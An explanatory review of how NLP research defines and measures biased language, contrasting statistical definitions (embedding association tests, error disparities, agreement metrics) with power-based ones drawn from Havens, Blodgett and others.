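# Defining biased language in NLP by power relations: what the definition includes and what it leaves out

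## What does it mean to call a text biased?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds systems to read, sort, translate and write human language. These systems learn from text that people wrote. Many researchers study whether that text, or what the systems do with it, is biased, but they have not agreed on what the word means. Some use a statistical definition, in which bias is a measured deviation from a reference value, such as an equal association between words, a group's share of the population or an equal error rate. Others use a power-based definition, in which bias depends on how wording affects relations between groups of people. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Edinburgh, gives the best-known power-based definition. It calls language biased when it creates or reinforces unequal power among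 people, favouring some and harming others with words that narrow or demean who they are.

### Wording, systems and authors

Havens and colleagues reprint the sentence "A lawyer must always carry his phone" from an earlier catalogue of gender bias. One reader may object that "his" leaves out every lawyer who is not a man. Another, who thinks statistically, may not object to a single sentence but will want to know how often "lawyer" appears with "his" across a whole collection of texts. A third may defend the wording, since English writers began to use "he" as a universal term in the eighteenth century, and by that rule the sentence covers all lawyers.

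A text can also be called biased for how it identifies people. The catalogue of the University of Edinburgh's archives describes a group portrait of "Laurencin, Apollinaire, and Picasso and his mistress". The line contains no slur and may be accurate, but it names three of the sitters and identifies the fourth only as Picasso's mistress. In *Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation*, Havens, Terras and colleagues (2022) use it as an example of what they call omission, which includes defining a person by their relation to someone else.

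These complaints all concern what a text says, but much of the NLP literature is about how a system behaves. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers apply the phrase "racial bias" to quite different findings. In one, a sentiment analysis program, which scores how positive or negative a text is, gives a sentence different scores depending on whether the names in it are typical of African Americans or of European Americans. The sentence may contain nothing objectionable, in which case the fault is in the program.

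Blodgett and colleagues also list the finding that programs that detect offensive language rate tweets as more offensive when they have features of African-American English. This puts the people who wrote the tweets at a disadvantage, whatever the tweets are about. Blodgett and colleagues object that loose terminology hides the difference between bias expressed in a text and bias against the person who wrote it.

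The distinction matters in practice because fixing one problem may not fix another. Rewriting the archive's line about Picasso would not help the people whose tweets the detector marks down, and a detector that treated every dialect alike could still fail to flag that line. Evidence of one problem is not evidence of another, although they are connected, since a system trained on biased wording may reproduce it.

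### Deviation from a standard

In an excerpt from *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly traces the word "bias" to the game of lawn bowls in the 1500s. Makers weighted one side of each ball, usually with lead, so that it curved instead of rolling straight. Most current uses of the word keep the idea of something pulled off its proper course, which presupposes that there is a proper course.

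Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard. An estimate is statistically biased if it departs from the true value in the population, and a judgement is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm. Standards can also be legal or social, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is the share of women in two American professions, 7.8% in aerospace engineering and 97% in speech and language pathology. Both figures differ from women's share of the population. Whether either is a moral bias depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be, and on facts about how people enter the professions that the percentages do not include.

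Danks and London add that the two gaps may not be equally informative. Given a history of workplace discrimination against women, a shortfall of women is more likely to reflect discrimination than a shortfall of men. Here, history serves as evidence of a gap's likely cause. Power-based definitions go further and make inequality between groups part of the standard itself.

Standards can also conflict. Danks and London imagine developers training a program to allocate healthcare. If the current distribution of care is unjust, the developers might deliberately train the program on data that show the distribution they want. The program would then be biased by the statistical standard so that it could be unbiased by the moral one. A request for an "unbiased" system is therefore incomplete unless it names a standard.

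Whether a text counts as biased can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose an archive contains 100 sentences in which a pronoun refers to a lawyer, and 70 of the pronouns are masculine. Compared with an equal split, that is 20 too many. If 60% of today's lawyers are men, it is 10 too many compared with the profession today. If the documents date from decades when 95% of lawyers were men, it is 25 too few compared with the profession then, and the archive leans towards women. Such counts can also be relevant to people who don't prefer statistical definitions. Havens and colleagues do not regard a single "he" as inherently biased, but they would take a large surplus of masculine pronouns as a sign of bias in the collection overall.

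Kelly's account is close to that of Danks and London but more demanding. He takes bias to be a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A loaded coin is biased because it departs from the standard of a fair coin, but calling it biased blames nobody. A referee who favours one team departs from a norm of impartiality, and calling the referee biased is a criticism. Kelly also observes that many biases break a symmetry by treating like cases differently.

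The reviewer of *Bias* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* challenges Kelly's account with the example of a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker for a certain kind of collision, even when the defender is at fault, and does so equally often for both teams. On Kelly's account, this referee is biased because he systematically departs from the rules, but the reviewer thinks most people would just call him incompetent. Kelly's general answer to such cases is that he is sharpening the concept, so it may differ from ordinary usage in borderline cases. The reviewer still seems to have a point, at least about texts. A catalogue that leaves out only the women's names is biased because it puts particular people at a disadvantage, whereas one that misspells everybody's name is careless.

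Philosophers also dispute whether bias is bad by definition. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives a "functional" account on which it is not. On this account, evidence usually leaves several conclusions open, and a bias is whatever steers a mind or a program towards one of them. For instance, human vision interprets shading as if light came from above, which lets people see depth in flat shading. Such a bias is mostly useful, and a further theory is needed to identify which biases are harmful. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects to positing any sense of "bias" that implies no criticism. Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, disagrees with both. He keeps the non-critical sense, but argues that in many standard cases of bias the evidence does not leave conclusions open in the way Johnson describes.

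Under a statistical definition of biased text, someone who finds a deviation still has to argue that it is wrong. The power-based definition includes harm and inequity, so anyone who calls a sentence biased is already claiming that something is wrong with it, and has to make that argument before applying the label.

Many researchers who write about bias don't define it. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Ghosh and Wilson of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models, 82% of which gave no working definition. Murray-Rust and colleagues say that bias is always relative to some standard, even an unstated one. For a system that makes decisions about people, the law or a benchmark can provide that standard. They argue that nothing provides it for a language model in general use, because there is no decision to audit. They would rather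 ask about a model's positionality, meaning the social position its output reflects. A line in an archive catalogue is not a decision about anyone either. The power-based definition offers a standard for such cases, though not everybody will accept it.

### Biased systems and the harms they do

Havens and colleagues and Murray-Rust and colleagues both use Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 definition of bias for computer systems, as opposed to wording. A computer system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair. A spelling checker that flags misspelt words treats poor spellers systematically worse, but hardly unfairly. One that flags Nigerian surnames and passes English ones meets both conditions. The words "in favour of others" also exclude a bad referee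 who treats both sides equally badly.

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort such biases by where they enter:

- Preexisting bias comes from the society in which people build the system. A translation program might learn from its training text that lawyers are "he".
- Technical bias comes from design decisions. A database with only two values for gender has no correct entry for some of the people in it, whatever its designers intended.
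- Emergent bias appears in use. Developers might build a program on modern prose and a library might then run it on eighteenth-century letters, where it misreads the people described.

The categories can overlap. The two-valued database probably partly reflects what its designers already believed about gender, which would make its bias preexisting as well as technical.

Researchers also distinguish between the kinds of harm that biased text can cause. One is representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted. Blodgett and colleagues include showing a group less favourably, demeaning it and failing to recognise that it exists. The description of the unnamed woman in the Picasso portrait is an example, if one accepts the complaint. The archive's catalogue is public, and everyone who searches it for the portrait sees her identified only by her relationship to a man.

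Allocational harm is the unfair withholding of a resource or opportunity, such as credit or a job. In the experiments reported in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, language models were more likely to assign low-prestige jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard American English. The researchers constructed the tasks, so no real applicant lost a job, but the harm would arise if an employer screened applicants with such a model.

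Some harms are hard to classify as either representational or allocational. A system may work less well for some people, for instance by misunderstanding their dialect. Blodgett and colleagues classify this as a representational harm. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* treats it separately, as a "quality-of-service" harm, and Havens and colleagues describe unequal performance as a step by which representational harm can lead to allocational harm. Two studies that count harms of a given kind may therefore be counting different things.

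### Annotation and agreement

To use any definition of biased text on a large scale, researchers have to operationalise it, which means turning it into labels or measurements for passages of text. They usually do this through annotation, in which people, or sometimes a model, label text according to written instructions. A program can then learn from the labels. Before relying on the labels, researchers check inter-annotator agreement, which is how consistently different annotators give the same text the same label.

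One common measure is the F1 score. Suppose that Ana and Ben each read 100 catalogue descriptions and mark the ones that contain an omission. Ana marks 40, Ben marks 50, and 27 descriptions have a mark from both. Treat Ana's marks as the expected answers and Ben's as predictions:

- Precision is the share of Ben's marks that Ana shares: 27/50 = 0.54.
- Recall is the share of Ana's marks that Ben found: 27/40 = 0.675.
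- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.54 × 0.675 / (0.54 + 0.675) = 0.60.

Swapping Ana and Ben swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. An F1 of 1 means they marked exactly the same descriptions, and 0 means they marked none in common. When annotators mark particular words, researchers must also decide what counts as a match. Havens and colleagues count two annotations as agreeing if they have the same label and their stretches of text overlap at all. This is more lenient than requiring identical stretches, but it suits their purpose of training a program to classify whole descriptions.

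F1 does not correct for chance agreement, and two people who each mark half of the items at random will often agree. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the annotators' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Ana and Ben disagree on 36 of the 100 descriptions, and about 50 disagreements would be expected by chance, so their alpha is roughly 0.28. Their F1 on the same labels is 0.60, so an F1 from one study is not comparable with an alpha from another.

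Low agreement between annotators can mean that the instructions were vague, that the annotators were careless, or that they understood the instructions the same way but hold different standards. Comparing scores sometimes gives a hint about the cause. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, annotators judged first whether a comment concerned gender and then whether what it said about gender was negative, positive or neutral. In all three countries they agreed less about tone than about whether the comment concerned gender. Carelessness would presumably have lowered both scores, so the likelier explanation is that tone is harder to judge.

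## What does a statistical definition count as bias?

The measurement in a statistical definition may be an association between words, a count of how often a group appears, or a program's predictions. The reference value is usually harder to agree on than the measurement.

### Associations between words

Programs calculate with numbers, so a word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers (often 300) that marks a point in space. An algorithm computes the vectors from a large body of text, based on which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. "Nurse" will be near "doctor" and far from "gravel". The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the words are largely unrelated.

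*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test. It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories. People sort faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists infer that people link flowers with pleasantness. The embedding test uses these cosines in place of reaction times. The version published in *Science*, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), no longer had "necessarily" in its title.

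The test needs four lists of words. Two contain target words, X and Y, such as two groups of occupations. The other two contain attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. For each target word w, the differential association is its average closeness to A minus its average closeness to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size then compares the two target lists:

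effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Here is an example with invented cosines, where X is "engineer" and "programmer", and Y is "nurse" and "librarian".

| Target word | he | man | she | woman | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.10 |
| programmer | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 | +0.06 |
| nurse | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.12 |
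| librarian | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

The mean of s is 0.08 for X and −0.08 for Y, a difference of 0.16. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.086, so the effect size is 0.16 / 0.086, or about 1.86. The highest possible effect size is 2.

The standard here is equality between the two target lists, so if every occupation leaned towards men by the same amount, the score would be zero. The effect size shows how cleanly the lists separate, not how far apart they are. If every value of s in the table were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.86, because the standard deviation would shrink too.

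The test also estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, by reshuffling the target words between the two lists. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in six. Sixteen words can be split into two lists of eight in 12,870 ways. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that published studies usually rely on small word lists and often include no neutral words for comparison. Without neutral words, it is hard to know whether the gap between "engineer" and "nurse" is larger than the gap between two words picked at random.

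Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on an existing embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. Names typical of European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of African Americans (1.41). Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (1.81). The researchers warn against comparing these figures with effect sizes from the psychological test, because the "subjects" here are words, not people.

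*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applies a standard of equality to each word separately. It sets aside words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman". Every other word should be equally close to "he" and "she", and any difference suggests bias. By this standard, a vocabulary in which every occupation leaned towards men would be biased throughout, although the association test would give it a score of zero.

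Bolukbasi and colleagues took their title from an analogy that a word embedding completed by arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to ...". An embedding trained on Google News articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". They also describe indirect bias, in which two neutral words are close because of gender. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attribute about two thirds of its association with "softball" to gender.

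In all of this work, the researchers chose the words, so they could miss stereotypes they had not thought of. The algorithm in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) searches an embedding for associations without requiring researchers to choose the words. Crowdworkers found the results largely consistent with human stereotypes.

### Counts of people and pronouns

*Sexist textbooks*, an automated analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, includes a simpler measure, a count of the sentences in which a job title appears with a male or female word. The researchers leave out sentences that contain both male and female words, and they admit that the method makes mistakes. For example, "He went to the doctor" is counted as a reference to a male doctor, although the sentence doesn't indicate the doctor's gender.

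As with the pronouns for lawyers, the usual baselines are parity and a group's share of some population. Parity is an obvious choice for invented characters in a schoolbook, since the author could have made any of them a woman, but it is less obvious for a history of the Napoleonic Wars. The historian could defend mentioning far more men than women by pointing to the share of men in the armies, and a critic could reply that the historian didn't have to write mostly about armies.

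Raw counts can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers tend to mention what readers would not assume. Counting only those phrases would suggest that nursing is a male profession. Embeddings partly avoid this problem because they draw on all the contexts in which a word appears, and in them "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

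An encyclopedia could also have as many articles about women as about men and still treat them unequally. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite research which found that Wikipedia articles about women emphasize their gender and their husbands more than articles about men emphasize the equivalent facts.

### Predictions and errors

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, are concerned with programs that predict something about people or their language. They start from a definition used in educational testing, on which a test is biased if it gives systematically different predictions for groups that are in fact the same on whatever the test is meant to predict. They then define two disparities, where Y is the true or intended value, Ŷ is the prediction and A is an attribute such as gender or age:

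- An outcome disparity exists when the distribution of predictions, Q(Ŷ|A), differs from an ideal distribution, P(Y|A).
- An error disparity exists when the size of the error, |Y − Ŷ|, differs systematically between people with different values of A.

The standard for errors is that they should be equally common across groups. Their example is the "Wall Street Journal effect". Researchers used articles from that newspaper to train many of the programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. These programs make more errors the less a writer resembles the newspaper's typical author of the 1980s and 1990s.

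Researchers have to supply the ideal distribution for outcomes themselves. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult because the current distribution in the population may be unknown, or may differ from what most people consider ideal, as with the share of women in computer science. People may also disagree about the ideal on moral grounds. In that case, Shah and colleagues suggest agreeing on a direction, such as a more even use of pronouns for computer scientists, without fixing an end point.

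The choice of baseline affects what a developer has to repair. Shah and colleagues report that in one collection of captioned images, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned women, and that models trained on the collection predicted a woman 63% of the time. Suppose there are 1,000 such pictures, each showing one person, with 580 women and 420 men, and a model labels 630 of the people as women. That is 50 too many compared with the collection and 130 too many compared with parity, but 80 of the 130 come from the pictures and only 50 from the model. If the model labels every woman correctly, there is also an error disparity, because it mislabels 50 of the 420 men, or about 12%.

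People who agree that error rates should be equal still have to decide which errors to count. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained programs to detect hate speech on Twitter. False alarms, which lower precision, censor harmless tweets, and missed cases, which lower recall, leave people exposed to abuse. With one embedding algorithm, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women. With another, it was 4 points lower. Recall was 6 points lower for hate speech aimed at men with both algorithms. Whether the detectors served women worse than men therefore depended on which error was counted and on the choice of embedding algorithm, a technical decision that had nothing to do with gender.

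### Accurate associations

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that "bias" in machine learning means prior information, and that no system can learn without it. The association of flowers with pleasantness is a harmless bias in this sense. They call harmful biases "prejudices" and argue that only the consequences distinguish these from other biases, so a programmer could not find the prejudices by inspecting the numbers.

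They also found that some associations match facts about the world. They measured how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with female words, and this correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. For first names that both men and women have, the strength of the association correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name who were women.

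The high correlation gives some support to the defence that the embedding is accurate. On this view, "nurse" is close to "she" because most nurses are women, and correcting the embedding would make it less accurate. But the correlation shows only that occupations with more women have more female associations, roughly in proportion. An embedding that doubled every gap between men and women would have exactly the same correlation. The kitchen captions show that models can learn a real difference and then exaggerate it.

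Even a perfectly accurate association describes a group and can be wrong about an individual. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues gave Google Translate two Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so the sentences did not give either person's gender, but Google Translate returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." If the doctor is a woman, the translation is false, even if the association matches the labour market exactly.

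How a system uses the associations in an embedding matters too. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compare two programs. Occupational stereotypes would do harm in a program that assesses job applicants, but they are the information a historian wants from a program that analyses old job advertisements to find out whether men or women did the work. In their words, "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought." They are therefore sceptical of attempts to remove bias from embeddings, and prefer to leave the associations in and control how a system acts on them. Bolukbasi and colleagues worry more about amplification. They describe a search engine that ranks the web page of a student called John above an otherwise identical page for Mary, because the embedding places computer science closer to male names. They would rather correct the embedding before anyone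 builds on it.

An accurate association matches the labour market but deviates from equality. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues recognise that some associations are accurate because of past injustice. If an association is accurate, the text does not misrepresent the world, but repeating the pattern may still do harm. Supporters of a power-based definition would usually object to that harm.

### A formula with a norm inside it

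Some recent definitions are statistical in form but have a moral or legal standard as the reference value. Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-level Bias Elimination through a Decoding Approach with Knowledge Augmentation*, present AMBEDKAR, a method for reducing caste and religious bias in language models. Its name honours B. R. Ambedkar, the principal architect of the Indian constitution. They define bias as a systematic deviation of a model's outputs from a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses". In symbols, a model f is biased if there is some set of inputs S for which

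D_f(y | x ∈ S) ≠ D_Y\*(y | x ∈ S)

where the left side is the distribution of the model's responses and the right side is the distribution of appropriate ones. The deviation must also be structured and repeatable, which excludes random error.

All the moral content is in Y\*, the set of appropriate responses, and the formula would work equally well with any other set. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues base their set on Articles 14 to 17 of the Indian constitution, which guarantee equality before the law, forbid discrimination by caste and religion, and abolish untouchability. This makes the standard helpfully explicit, so an Indian reader who disagrees with it knows what to argue against.

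Their measurements follow the definition less closely than one might expect. They took sentences from Indian news articles, removed the name of the caste or religion, and asked models to rewrite the passage and fill in the gap. The bias score is the percentage of gaps that the model fills correctly. In their example, a community in Uttar Pradesh has protested against a cut in job quotas. A model that supplies the correct name, "Dalit" (people whom the caste system treated as untouchable), scores 100%, and one that supplies "Muslim" scores 0%.

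The reasoning is that a model can recover the identity only if it ties that identity closely to the context. That association is reasonable to study, but this definition counts accurate guesses as bias and misses some bad errors. A model that wrote "Muslim" into every passage about terrorism would score as biased on the articles that mentioned Muslims and as unbiased on those that mentioned somebody else, even though its guesses in the latter would be false accusations.

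When AMBEDKAR removes a stereotype, it can also remove any mention of discrimination. Given a sentence in which an election candidate feels discriminated against, an uncorrected model wrote that the speaker was a Dalit who faced discrimination. With AMBEDKAR, the speaker became a teacher who recognises that personal identity can influence public engagement "in various ways". Articles 15 and 16 allow special provision for disadvantaged classes, so the same constitution could probably support a different Y\*, in which naming discrimination against Dalits is a fair response.

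### Do association scores predict behaviour?

Early researchers on bias in NLP often tried to make embeddings fairer, hoping that this would make systems fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could find no research confirming that it did, so they tested it. They trained English and Spanish embeddings with two algorithms and altered them to weaken or strengthen the bias. They then built programs on each embedding and checked whether the association score rose and fell with the bias in the programs' behaviour.

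One task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, and a program that associates farmers with men may get it wrong. On this task, association scores correlated moderately with the program's bias for one embedding algorithm and not for the other. For hate speech, the relationship was inconsistent, and in some conditions the correlation was negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test the finished application rather than rely on association scores.

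Later work suggests that mismatched words were part of the problem. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that the earlier study compared associations with mathematics, science, art, career and family to errors about professions. They repeated the study with 45 versions of the embeddings and took the words for the association test from the same data as the task. For pronouns, this gave correlations between 0.83 and 0.91, while the old word lists gave correlations close to zero. For hate speech, the correlations remained weak even with matched words, perhaps because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

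*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports the same sensitivity. A measure that had correlated strongly with biased behaviour stopped doing so when the researchers calculated it on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). So an association score can predict behaviour when it concerns the same words as the task, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether it does. A score of zero doesn't mean that the system is fair, either. Katô and Miyao found that a program built on an embedding with a score of zero still had an F1 about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences.

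Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that debiasing methods for embeddings cover up bias without removing it. The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, moves "nurse" until it is equally close to "he" and "she". But as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues explain, the word keeps the same cluster of nearest neighbours, so it could still sit among other stereotypically female occupations. A program could then treat these words alike, even though none of them is close to "she" any more and the association test would show an improvement.

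These studies mostly concern static embeddings, an older technology that gives "nurse" the same vector in every sentence. Current language models compute a new representation for each context. Katô and Miyao say that their results do not apply directly to large language models, although they cite a 2022 study of 19 pre-trained models in which matching the words also mattered. Researchers have adapted the association test in several ways. Shah and colleagues describe one method, which leaves a blank in a sentence such as "___ is a nurse" and compares the probability the model assigns to "she" with the probability it assigns when the occupation is blank too. Other methods pair a stereotypical sentence with an anti-stereotypical one and record which the model rates as more probable.

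Researchers also test what systems do, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommended, but they still have to choose a measure. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports an audit of software that ranks job applications. In all nine variants designed to reveal bias, enough of the original top ten stayed in the top ten to pass the usual threshold of 0.80. This measure misses changes within the top ten, such as an applicant dropping from first place to tenth. On a measure of ranking quality, two of the variants fell into the range that calls for investigation. The unaltered applications fell into the same range, and the paper attributes their result to the general quality of the ranking, not to bias.

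### Large collections of text

Although association scores are weak evidence about systems, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend them for examining bias in human writing. Anyone with the same embedding and word lists will get the same score, whereas two people reading the same archive rarely reach the same conclusion. The scores can also replicate across different texts. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated their tests on an embedding trained on Google News, every effect was again large, and the gender associations of the occupations correlated at 0.88 with those from the web.

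The measures also work on more text than anyone could read. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used more than 630 billion English words to study "person" and "people". These words ought to apply equally to everyone, but writers use them in ways that prioritize men over women. A reader could read thousands of the sentences without finding one to object to, because the pattern appears only across the whole collection.

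*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* extends the association test to 82 language editions of Wikipedia and to web text in 75 languages, and reports stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. The researchers translated the English word lists for this, which can cause problems that are easy to miss. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods* reports that models for less-studied languages sometimes lacked the words its researchers wanted to test, so they had to substitute similar ones. Spanish has plenty of data, but its grammatical gender can distort the results. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that nearly all the nouns for science and art in the existing Spanish lists were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to be close together in an embedding whatever they mean. They replaced many of the nouns with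 adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form.

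## Why did researchers want power in the definition?

In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues surveyed the NLP literature and found that many researchers measured bias without explaining whom it harmed or why. Their work provided much of the argument for a definition of biased text based on power, though they did not propose a definition themselves. Havens and colleagues drew on their work later that year.

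### A survey of 146 papers

Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP research, for papers available before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". They kept the papers about social bias and discarded those about other kinds, such as media bias. To find papers without either keyword, they followed citations to and from the ones they had. This gave them 146 papers. They left out research that uses NLP to measure bias in text or in society, such as counts of women in schoolbooks, so their figures describe only work on biased systems.

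They then recorded which harms each paper gave as its motive, and which harms its technique could measure or reduce.

| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and language typical of a group | 47 | 42 |
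| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

A paper can appear in more than one row. The largest mismatch is in allocational harms, since 30 papers gave them as a motive but only four had a technique for addressing them. Researchers often warned that a biased embedding might keep people from getting jobs if a company used it to filter résumés, but they then measured stereotypes in the embedding without testing any résumé filter. This gap was serious because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues later found no reliable correlation between such measurements and bias in applications that use the embeddings.

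Blodgett and colleagues also found that 32% of the papers had no apparent normative motive, meaning they gave no reason to think anyone was being wronged. Many of these focused on system performance. One paper on machine translation treated better translations for sentences involving men as a source of errors. Other papers gave a moral reason but left it vague. One said that no NLP system should discriminate against people on demographic grounds, but didn't explain how a system could discriminate.

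### Language and social hierarchy

Blodgett and colleagues made three recommendations to researchers. The first is to draw on work outside NLP about language and social hierarchies, and to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. The second is to state why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom, including the values behind that judgement. The third is to study the experience of the people a system affects, and to question the power that technologists have over them, including the power to decide whether to build the system.

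The recommendations rest on an argument from sociolinguistics, the study of language in society. Part of the argument is that people use labels to sort each other into groups, and that a label can convey where a group ranks as well as who belongs to it. Stereotypes then attach to the label. This helps explain why people fight over labels, as in the American campaign to stop calling immigrants "illegal". Blodgett and colleagues take these fights as evidence of how closely language and hierarchy are connected. The fights show that people on both sides think the words matter, but they don't show whether changing a word changes a group's standing. Even Blodgett and colleagues describe the effect of gender-fair language as a hope.

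The rest of the argument is about attitudes to ways of speaking. People regard some varieties of a language as correct and others as ignorant, and often extend that judgement to the speakers. African-American English has consistent grammatical rules, but many Americans still hear it as bad English. This puts its speakers at a disadvantage at school and when they look for housing. In court, people misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony.

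Blodgett and colleagues apply this to six papers on how NLP systems handle African-American English. Four report only that programs for tasks such as labelling parts of speech work less well on the dialect. The other two, on detectors of offensive language, also warn that rating the dialect as offensive may lead to the removal of its speakers' tweets, make others think worse of the dialect, or push speakers to write differently. Blodgett and colleagues think even these two leave out the most important part, the history of racial hierarchy in the United States.

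The researchers' best argument for considering power is probably that some errors are worse than others even when they are equally frequent. Suppose a program makes as many mistakes on recipes as on African-American English. A purely statistical definition would treat the two alike. But the mistakes on African-American English are worse because they repeat an old judgement that its speakers are unintelligent, and nobody has judged cooks this way from the grammar of recipes. A researcher needs to know about that judgement to see the difference.

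### What the surveys can't show

The review that Murray-Rust and colleagues cite, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025), appeared five years later and covered 189 papers from ten years of the ACL Anthology and three major AI conferences. According to its abstract, 155 of them had no working definition of bias, and 94 of those had appeared in the past five years, mostly after Blodgett and colleagues had asked for definitions. The introduction gives 74 out of 136 instead. The number of papers on bias was growing quickly, so these counts don't show that practice was getting worse. Only three papers defined bias with explicit reference to the advice of Blodgett and colleagues.

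Ghosh and Wilson also found that 151 of the 189 papers studied gender bias, compared with 57 that studied race or ethnicity. Of the 151 gender papers, 138 considered only men and women. The usual explanation was that datasets with gender labels were easy to obtain. This fits Blodgett and colleagues' worry that researchers would measure what was convenient instead of what mattered most.

However, not all of the 155 papers classed as having "no working definition" lacked a definition of any kind. While 61 gave only examples of bias, the other 94 measured or defined it mathematically. One of these defined gender bias in image search as the normalised difference between the numbers of images of each gender. This is a clear statistical definition with parity as its standard, though it includes no reason for choosing parity. If all such papers counted as having a definition, up to 128 of the 189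 would have one.

Bhandari (2025) was more generous in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, accepting "worse performance on non-Western material" as a definition. Bhandari found that 15 of 20 papers from 2025 defined bias concretely, though only nine gave clear normative reasoning. One person selected and classified the papers, so these counts are weak evidence of a trend.

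None of the surveys tested whether the undefined measures were wrong. A team could report that a detector flags African-American English too often without making a moral argument, and the finding would be just as useful to someone who had one. A team could also state its values carefully and then measure them badly. Checking the measures is a separate task; for example, *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten instruments on ten leading models.

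*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) provides better evidence that definitions matter. People and language models rated media bias under different definitions. Their ratings shifted with the definition, and the shift was larger for most of the models than for the people. So a reader who doesn't know which definition the raters used may not know what a bias score means.

### Who controls the data

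Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) go further in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, arguing that talk of bias distracts researchers from asking who has power over the data. In 2015, Facebook enforced its "real name" policy with an algorithm that flagged names with several words or unusual capitals. It rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America, and Facebook cancelled their accounts. An engineer might conclude that the training data contained too few Indigenous names and add more. Miceli and colleagues call this approach "not wrong" but insufficient, because it doesn't address who decides what a real name is or whether Facebook needs the policy.

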